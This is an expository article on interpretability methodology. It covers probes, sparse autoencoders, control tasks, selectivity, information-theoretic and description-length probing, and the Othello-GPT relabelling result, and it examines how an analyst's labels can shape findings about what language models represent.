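# When Interpretability Findings Reflect the Analyst's Concepts Rather Than the Model's

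## How a finding about a network is made, and where the analyst's concepts enter

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what any of them stands for. Researchers examine the numbers inside a trained network and look for something a person can recognise, such as a part of speech or the position of a piece on a game board.

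Interpretability findings usually take the form "this network represents X" or "this part of the network computes X", where X is nearly always a human concept. In many methods the researcher supplies X before the analysis starts, and in others the researcher fixes the form X may take or names it afterwards. Such a finding can therefore describe the network, the researcher's own categories, or a mixture of the two that is hard to separate.

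### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds something to each vector. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector a layer produces for one position is called an activation. A layer's activations, viewed as carrying information about the input, are called a representation. BERT, an older model that learned to fill in hidden words from their context and is small by current standards, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers.

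An activation h with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is a vector v of length one in that space. The dot product v·h measures how far the activation extends along v. If the activations of nouns extend far along some v and those of other words do not, researchers call v a "noun direction". They work with directions because single neurons, which are the individual entries of h, tend to respond to unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) cites a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars.

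This practice rests on two hypotheses. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction v, so the projection v·h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding v to the activation changes the network's behaviour accordingly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version, which covers all concepts, from a weak one, which covers some, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. The second hypothesis concerns features, which are properties that a network is said to represent, usually as directions. According to this superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. Superposition would explain the lipstick-and-boar neurons, although Barez and colleagues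 note that such neurons can arise in other ways.

### The main methods

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Belinkov describes the steps in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). The researcher runs text x through a trained network f, records the activations f_l(x) at layer l, and pairs each one with a label z, such as the word's part of speech. The researcher then trains a classifier g to predict z from f_l(x), keeping f fixed, and reports its accuracy. A linear probe scores each label using only a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The accuracy depends on g and the datasets used to train f and g, as well as on f itself.

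A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large set, called the dictionary:

x ≈ Σ_j z_j d_j, with few non-zero z_j

Each unit j, or latent, has a direction d_j and a strength z_j on the given input. The dictionary is larger than the activation, 32 times larger in the SAEs of Solinsky and Pakhomov. In the standard version, training minimises

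‖x − Σ_j z_j d_j‖² + λ Σ_j |z_j|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is a sparsity penalty. λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder gives up for sparsity. Without some pressure towards sparsity, the autoencoder could copy each entry of x into its own latent and leave the rest at zero, which would rebuild x perfectly without explaining anything about it. Designers usually also fix every d_j at length one, because training could otherwise lower the penalty without increasing sparsity, by shrinking the z_j and lengthening the d_j to match. Some SAEs, including those of Solinsky and Pakhomov, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

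A latent comes out of training without a name. A person or another language model then reads the passages on which the latent is most active and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples of such descriptions. The same procedure works for neurons.

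A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that researchers believe produces a given behaviour. Its nodes are components (attention heads, MLPs) or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. In a well-known example, a network is given the sequence A B C A B and predicts C. An attention head in an early layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. A later head, the induction head, uses that information to find C.

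An intervention changes an activation partway through a computation and measures the effect on the output. In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with a reference value, often from a run on a different input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If M is a score for the output, such as the margin by which the right answer leads, the effect is M(original run) − M(patched run). Researchers call this an interchange intervention when the replacement comes from another input and the aim is to test what that part of the network does. Other interventions set an activation to zero or erase one property from it.

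### Four places where the analyst's choices enter

Choices enter through the list of labels, the assumed form of a concept, the data, and the name of the result.

Labels matter most for probes. A part-of-speech probe measures how accurately the tags in an annotated corpus can be predicted from the network's representations, so it cannot reveal a category outside that tag set. Belinkov adds that researchers can probe only for what somebody has annotated, which often limits them to English text and certain properties, and that they pick properties they already expect to be relevant.

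The assumed form is less visible. A linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can separate, and an SAE describes every activation as a sparse sum of directions, whether or not the network is organised that way. In English grammar, for example, number is described as binary, singular or plural, and a probe with two labels builds in that assumption. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and removed the "plural" latents from the subject nouns of prompts such as "the men in the park". The model then produced singular verbs. Removing the corresponding "singular" latents had less effect, and they conclude that the model marks plural and leaves singular as the unmarked default. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) reports interventions showing that BERT, another language model, relies on separate subspaces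 for number in nouns and in verbs. A single linear probe could still read number from both, almost without loss, so a researcher with only the probe result would have reported one shared encoding.

The choice of data limits what a method can find. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) grouped BERT's activations by similarity, without labels, to avoid human bias in the choice of concepts. To fit the computation in memory, they first discarded closed-class words, which belong to small, fixed classes such as determiners and conjunctions. The method therefore could not find a cluster of determiners, even if BERT sharply distinguishes them from other words.

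Naming is the last step, and readers often remember only the name. Feldhus and Kopf warn that automatic descriptions change with the prompt and the model that writes them, and tend to be too broad. A phrase like "legal clauses" also covers far more text than the handful of passages it is based on.

### Three claims about "noun"

Someone who writes that a network "represents nouns" may be making any of three claims. The first is that the property can be decoded, meaning that a probe can tell from the activations whether a word is a noun. The second is that the network uses the property to produce its output. The third and most ambitious is that "noun" is one of the network's own categories, a division that exists in its activations independently of a researcher's labels. Lasri and colleagues describe decodability as necessary for use but not sufficient. Neither decodability nor use establishes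 whether the category is the network's own. Several experiments on BERT are relevant to these claims about nouns.

Decodability is easy to show. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations to classify words into twelve coarse parts of speech, including noun. The probe was right 92.3% of the time when BERT had seen the word and 84.4% when the word was masked, leaving only its context. Always guessing the most common tag would have scored 31.8%. Researchers still need to check this kind of accuracy against control tasks, which show how much a probe can memorise, and against random baselines such as an untrained network.

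To test for use, Elazar and colleagues erased the property and measured how well BERT could still predict words. Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe and removes from each activation the part that the probe relied on. For a probe with a single direction w, the step is

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

A new probe then trains on what is left, and the cycle repeats until no probe does appreciably better than guessing the most common tag. Erasing all twelve tags cut BERT's accuracy on masked words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 54.6%, so BERT does use part-of-speech information. But erasing only the distinction between nouns and everything else lowered accuracy by just 1.19 points, to 55.8%. Random erasures in that experiment lowered it by about 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the noun distinction accounts for only about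 0.3 to 0.7 points. The same operation for determiners lowered accuracy by 5.9 points.

The test's measure of how much a model uses a property also depends on the method used to erase that property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. The table gives their results for unmasked words after erasing the twelve coarse tags.

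| Erasure method | Directions removed | Word prediction (94.1% before) | After equal random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The estimated effect of removing the same property from the same network is thus 21 points, 7 points or 4, depending on the method. Much of the original effect probably came from other information lost by removing so many directions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues broke the results down by word class, BERT's accuracy on nouns dropped by 16.2 points with the older method and 5.1 with mean projection, and rose by 0.9 with LEACE. On determiners it dropped by about 68 points with either of the newer methods. The evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information is good for function words but weak for nouns. The noun results don't rule out that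 BERT uses it, since a network can compensate for the loss with a second copy of the information or by reaching the same output another way.

We can test whether "noun" is BERT's own category by seeing how its activations group when nobody supplies the tags. Dalvi and colleagues divided the final layer's activations into 1,000 clusters and counted a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens carried the same tag. About 30% of the clusters matched a fine-grained part of speech, and 50% matched after they merged the tags into nine coarse ones. Even these matches are weaker evidence than they seem. One cluster consists of places in Germany, and it can pass the test for "noun" because place names are nouns, although its members are evidently grouped because they are in Germany. Annotators examined 279 of the clusters and judged 243 meaningful. They used 174 different labels for these, of which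 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. Numbers, which a part-of-speech tagger treats as one class, fell into separate clusters for percentages and sums of money.

The clustering also depends on the analyst's choices. Dalvi and colleagues chose the number of clusters, 1,000, by hand, and using far fewer might have produced a cluster of nouns. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied the same 90% threshold to seven models. They also kept the number of clusters at 1,000, because two standard techniques for choosing it gave no reliable answer. They report that other settings give similar results. Between 44% and 72% of clusters matched a human-defined concept, from a list that included word endings and letter sequences as well as grammar.

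Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) compare decodable categories with a network's own more directly in *Asking without Telling*. They trained a probe on a larger version of BERT to tell named entities from other noun phrases, and let it sort the entities into up to 32 unlabelled classes. Agreement between its classes and the annotators' types (person, place, date and so on) was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary probe trained on the same network with those types as labels reached 0.87. The classes found in BERT separated dates but grouped people with places and nationalities, whereas in ELMo, an earlier language model, people formed their own group.

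Some of the grammarian's categories do seem to exist in the networks themselves. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) reports that models share representations of grammatical concepts across very different types of language. Using an English tag set would not by itself produce this overlap.

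## Control tasks and selectivity: does the probe read the representation or learn the task?

In the BERT experiments above, a linear probe identified a word's part of speech 92.3% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe's training rather than from BERT, because a probe has its own parameters and learns from labelled examples. It can learn which tag each word usually takes and use the activations only to tell one word from another. In English this would give the right tag in most cases, because most words nearly always take the same one. A probe that can recognise "the" and has seen it labelled as a determiner will tag it correctly, whether or not the network has anything like a category of determiners.

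In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out that if a representation preserves everything about its input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They propose measuring this capacity by training the same probe on a second task that it can solve only by memorising.

### Building a control task

The construction depends on the difference between a word type, which is an entry in the vocabulary, and a word token, which is one occurrence of it in a text. Part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a large corpus of annotated English, has 45 possible tags. For each word type v, Hewitt and Liang draw one of the 45 tags at random and call it C(v). They draw common tags more often than rare ones, so that the overall mix of labels stays about the same. Every token then receives the tag of its type, whatever the context:

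f_control(x₁, …, x_T) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_T))

If "run" is randomly assigned the preposition tag, it has that tag in both "a run" and "they run". The control task uses the same activations, possible outputs and probe as the real task, and only the labels differ.

Since the labels are random, the label of "walked" gives no information about the label of "jumped". The probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorize that word's label. It can only guess on words missing from its training data. The best possible score is therefore the share of test tokens whose word types appeared in training, plus the gain from correct guesses on the rest.

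Some tasks have no fixed list of outputs. In dependency edge prediction, the probe must find the word on which a given word grammatically depends, so the number of possible answers grows with the length of the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control for this task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: its tokens always attach to themselves, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

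Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A high value means the probe does well on the real labels and could not have done nearly as well by memorising words.

### What the control showed on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, using about 40,000 sentences. The MLP probes in the table have 1,000 units in each hidden layer. The bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe but takes pairs of words.

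| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

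(The paper's running text gives the bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout.)

On parts of speech, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP are almost equally accurate. But the MLP also reached 92.8% accuracy on meaningless labels, so its 97.3% on parts of speech is much weaker evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. The linear probe also memorised many of the meaningless labels. On dependency edges, the one-layer MLP did slightly better on the random control task than on the real one.

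Several ways of restraining the probe raised selectivity. Cutting the one-layer MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 left its tagging accuracy at 97.2% and lowered its control accuracy to 80.6%, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependency edges, where it raised the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging but badly hurt accuracy on edges. Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. It lowered the selectivity of both MLPs on tagging, though it raised the bilinear probe's to 16.7. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging. Even after this tuning, the linear and bilinear probes remained the most selective.

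Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. The MLP was better than the linear probe at separating adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment". But it often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns, which the linear probe did much less often. They guess that the MLP combined separate cues for plurals and names into a category of its own making, which would make the error a small example of a finding that comes from the probe.

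The control task also changed a comparison between ELMo's layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe (97.2% against 96.6%). But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and rely on the word's identity to tag it. These results left it unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

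### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the whole question rests on a mistake. Researchers often describe probing as a way to find out how much information a representation holds about a property. Information theory has an exact measure for that, mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

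Here T is the label and R the representation. H(T) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before anyone looks at the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe q provides an estimate of the second term through its average loss, H_q(T | R). The loss can never be lower than the true value, so

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe predicts, the closer this bound is to the true value. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. On this view, a probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the structure.

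Their argument then goes further. By the data-processing inequality, computing on data can lose information but never add any. BERT computes its activations from the sentence S, so the activations cannot hold more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that BERT never gives two different words in context exactly the same activation. This is a mild assumption, because the sentences are countable and the activations lie in a continuous space. It means that someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, and the inequality then applies in both directions:

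I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The activations therefore hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does. The same is true for any property of the sentence and any network that maps different inputs to different activations, so no experiment is needed to determine whether such a network encodes the property.

Pimentel and colleagues replace control tasks with control functions, which leave the labels alone and change the representation. A control function c might swap each activation for a fixed vector that depends only on the word type, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in the swap:

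G(T, R, c) = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues estimated this gain for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using fastText vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word, as the control. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so the gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. Only five of the eleven languages showed a positive gain, and none exceeded 9%. In Turkish the estimate was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, and they attribute such results to the difficulty of fitting the probes on limited data. For dependency labels, the gain was positive in every language tested but reached at most 12%. Knowing which word it is seems to provide most of the information needed to tag a word. With a perfect probe, the gain would equal the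 information that context adds about a word's tag in general, so it would measure a property of the language rather than of BERT.

Pimentel and colleagues also object that a control task gives each word only one label, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. "Love", for example, would always be a noun or always a verb. The ideal solution to such a task is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unknown words, which does not resemble language. They add that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. As for the names ending in -s, they reply that the more complex probe makes fewer errors overall, so it will mislead researchers less often.

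Control tasks and control functions may be more similar than this dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that the error in the estimated gain is the difference between how badly the probe fits the real representation and how badly it fits the altered one, so the error is small when the probe fits both about equally well. Belinkov cites the paper as showing that control tasks and control functions are almost equivalent as criteria, both in theory and in experiments.

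### Measuring how easy the property is to extract

The theorem is sound, but it mainly shows that the total amount of information is the wrong thing to measure. Pimentel and colleagues come close to conceding this. They acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, say they know of hardly any attempt to define "ease of extraction", and urge others to define it.

One definition had appeared shortly before. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. In information theory it holds as much about the sender's plans as the decrypted text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For any real observer the decrypted text is far more useful. Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers:

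H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

The first line is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach given X. The second, called V-information, is how much lower that loss is with X than with no input (∅). If V contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A network can therefore make parts of speech easier for predictors in V to recover from its representations than from the text, and a probe can measure the difference.

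In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues used this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. A table that assigns every sentence its own number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but the two aren't equally informative in practice. They conclude that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, so a linear probe tests whether the encoding is linear. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) still uses the definition, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information and little usable information.

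Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort of predicting labels from activations as the number of bits required to transmit the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the activations x₁ to x_n, but only the sender has the labels y₁ to y_n. If both already had the same trained probe p, the sender would need to transmit −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i) bits, which is the probe's total loss. But the receiver does not have the trained probe, so the sender must also transmit enough information for the receiver to obtain it.

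In the online version, the two sides agree on a probe architecture and a training procedure, and the sender transmits the labels in blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} log₂ p_{θ_i}(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | x_{t_i+1}, …, x_{t_{i+1}})

The first block, 0.1% of the data, is sent as though all labels were equally likely, which takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train a probe θ₁ on that block and use it to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with blocks that roughly double the total each time. If a simple rule links activations to labels, the probe learns it early and the later blocks take few bits. Random labels continue to take many bits, because the probe has to see each new word before it can predict the word's label. A second version, the variational code,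 adds the bits needed to encode the probe's weights to the expected loss.

The table gives the online results for predicting parts of speech from ELMo with a two-layer MLP of the kind that had shown very low selectivity. Layer 0 holds ELMo's context-independent word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags (kilobits) | Codelength, random tags (kilobits) |
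|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because the random tags depend only on the word, whereas some real tags depend on context that layer 0 lacks. The real tags still took far fewer bits to encode. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but codelength was shorter for the real tags in all ten. The variational code gave similar lengths. It also removes neurons that the probe can do without, so a researcher no longer has to find a suitably small probe by hand. At layer 1, the probe kept 55 and 35 neurons in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

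Hewitt and colleagues note, however, that description length also requires a choice of probe family, and that its penalty for complexity plays much the same role as choosing V. Whether a property counts as easy to extract therefore still depends on the kind of probe the researcher chooses.

These tools also help with the puzzle about ELMo's layers. In Voita and Titov's results, the real tags take 96 kilobits to transmit from the first layer and 115 from the second. Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to take word identity out of the comparison. One probe receives ELMo's layer 0 vector together with the activation under study, and another receives the layer 0 vector with zeros in place of the activation. The difference between their scores is what the activation adds to knowing the word. For fine-grained English tags, the usual method of subtracting a separate layer 0 score gave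 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the first layer's apparent lead therefore came from word identity, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. But the first layer still leads slightly, so the second layer's larger selectivity does not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

### Control accuracy also depends on the network

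Selectivity depends on the assumption that nothing in the network can help with random labels, so that control accuracy measures the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a problem with this assumption while testing a way of probing without a separate classifier. They appended the word in question to the sentence and had GPT-2 predict the label as the next token. They trained only a prefix, a run of vectors placed before the text to steer the model. They compared this method with ordinary probes, both on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

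| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods. But with the untrained network, it scored only 13.1% on the real tags, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP probe scored 47.9%. This suggests that prompting is the least able of the three to learn the task by itself. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the method. If it did, it would be the same for the trained and untrained networks, but it was lower with the untrained network for all three methods, and it collapsed for prompting.

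Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily it can identify words from the activations. Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the ELMo reversal implied this. Selectivity is still a fair way to compare two external probes on the same activations, since word identity is equally available to both. But it doesn't work well for comparing layers or networks, or for comparing a probe with a method that uses the network's own computation, such as prompting.

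### Matching the control to the confound

Assigning a random label to each word type tests for one shortcut, recognising the word. Belinkov notes that such control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Researchers now also probe for properties such as the state of a computation or the progress of an argument, where the likely shortcuts are different. In several papers from 2026, they design the control around the specific shortcut that concerns them.

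*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) trains a linear probe on activations from chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before it answers. Mehrafarin and Konstas patched activations from the tokens of these chains, one at a time, into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They called an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not, and trained the probe to tell the two apart. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small open model, the probe's average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.836. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. But activations from early in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting only an activation's position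 in the chain.

They used two controls. The origin control gives all activations at the same position one random label, much as Hewitt and Liang give every occurrence of a word the same label. Probes trained on it reached 0.615, which leaves a selectivity of 0.221. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and particular activations. Probes trained on this control reached 0.552, for a selectivity of 0.284. On average, position explains only a small part of the result. The margin varies by task. It was 0.100 over the origin control for Boolean expressions on LLaMA, and slightly negative for causal judgement on a second model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither control rules out every shortcut. For instance, a probe that recognised easy questions could score higher than both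 controls, because the shuffling also breaks the link between a label and its question.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that track a state through a sequence, such as whether a count is odd or even (the parity task) or how a series of brackets nests. Neighbouring labels in such a sequence depend on each other, and some labels are more likely at certain positions. The control therefore moves the whole run of labels from one sequence to another, which preserves both patterns. Over ten such shuffles, control probes for parity averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing from position alone gives 50%. The real probes scored at least 99.97%. For brackets, the control probes scored about 24% and the real probes about 100%. In these small artificial tasks, the probes evidently could memorise little.

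A control can also remove too much. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, taking the questions for each from a different benchmark. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 told the three apart perfectly. The researchers then used regression to subtract from the activations whatever the source benchmark, number of answer options and response length could predict. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the separation came entirely from format.

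The first probe result cannot support a claim about reasoning, since a probe that recognised the benchmark would score just as well. The corrected result doesn't show that Qwen fails to encode the kind of reasoning, either. The deductive, inductive and abductive questions each came from a different benchmark, so subtracting the source also subtracted the label, and accuracy would have dropped to chance even if Qwen did encode the kind of reasoning. To tell whether the probe detects the reasoning or the benchmark, researchers would need questions that call for different kinds of reasoning in the same format, or the same kind in several formats.

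Even a well-chosen control is an estimate with its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found this when probing for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. The probe is trained to separate questions the model may have seen from questions it has not, and it will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun extends Hewitt and Liang's control in two parts, a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that surface differences between the sets allow, and subtracts a baseline matched for those differences. One audit then gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence. When Braun recomputed the baseline with different random splits of the data, it varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the null distribution used to judge the result. Including that uncertainty raised the p-value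 to 0.0745. Selectivity calls for the same caution because it is a difference between two measured accuracies, though researchers often report it as a single number.

### Why a selective probe does not establish the model's categories

A good control can show that a property is easier to extract from a network's activations than memorisation or some other specific shortcut would explain. In Belinkov's view, such controls support relative claims about how extractable a property is, but absolute claims about the quality of a representation remain hard to make. Finding out whether the network uses the property requires an intervention.

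Selectivity also cannot show that the label is one of the network's own categories, because the control compares the researcher's labels with random ones, not with another sensible way of dividing up the words. Suppose someone merged the 45 tags into two invented classes, with nouns and adverbs in one and everything else in the other. If the linear probe's predictions on ELMo were merged in the same way, their accuracy would be at least 97.2%, since merging classes can only turn wrong answers into right ones. Random labels for word types would have no comparable pattern for the probe to exploit, so the invented classes could easily come out as selective, but nobody would conclude from this that ELMo has a category of nouns and adverbs.

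The named-entity experiment by Michael and colleagues shows the same gap with real categories, since the classes their probe formed on its own matched the annotators' types only loosely. A control task with random entity types would not have revealed this, because it tests only whether a probe could have memorised the annotators' labels.

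## When the probe's labels are not the variables the model uses

Researchers can compare a set of labels with a sensible alternative only if someone has thought of one. For Othello-GPT, a small network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, someone did, and probing with the new labels overturned a published conclusion about how the network represents the board.

### Othello-GPT: black and white, or mine and yours

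In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the enclosed discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal next moves from the moves so far. Each move was one of 60 arbitrary tokens, so the network received no information about a board, colours or rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The error rate was still 0.02% for a copy whose training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network can't simply have memorised sequences.

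Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% error rate on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with 25.4% on the random network. The team concluded that the network represents the board in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

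Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same network but changed the labels, calling a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the error rate at the best layer in each paper.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
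|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A little algebra explains the difference. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let p be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's, and let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Then m = c·p, and since p² = 1, also c = m·p. Suppose the activations contain m and p along two separate directions and nothing else about colour. A linear probe can then only compute a score

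s = a·m + b·p + k

and label the disc black when s is positive. A disc is black when m and p are both +1 or both −1, which gives the scores a + b + k and −a − b + k. Both must be positive, so their sum, 2k, must be positive too. A disc is white when m and p differ, which gives a − b + k and −a + b + k. Both must be negative, so 2k must also be negative. No choice of a, b and k satisfies both conditions, so no linear probe can read colour correctly in all four cases. (Its overall accuracy is still well above chance, partly because it can recognise empty squares.)

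A probe with a hidden layer, by contrast, can compute the product m·p. When m and p are each ±1, the product equals |m + p| − 1, and two hidden units are enough to compute the absolute value. The non-linear probe may therefore have computed the colour itself from two variables that the network stores separately.

The result also depends on which positions the researcher includes. At odd-numbered steps of a game, "mine" always means black, so labelling discs by owner gives the same labels as labelling them by colour. A linear colour probe trained only on those steps would have worked almost perfectly on them, and would have seemed to show that the network represents colour. At even-numbered steps, it would have labelled nearly every black disc white and nearly every white disc black.

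Both teams also intervened on the network. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until their non-linear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and the average was 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72. When they added the "empty" direction to erase a disc, it was 0.02, compared with 2.73.

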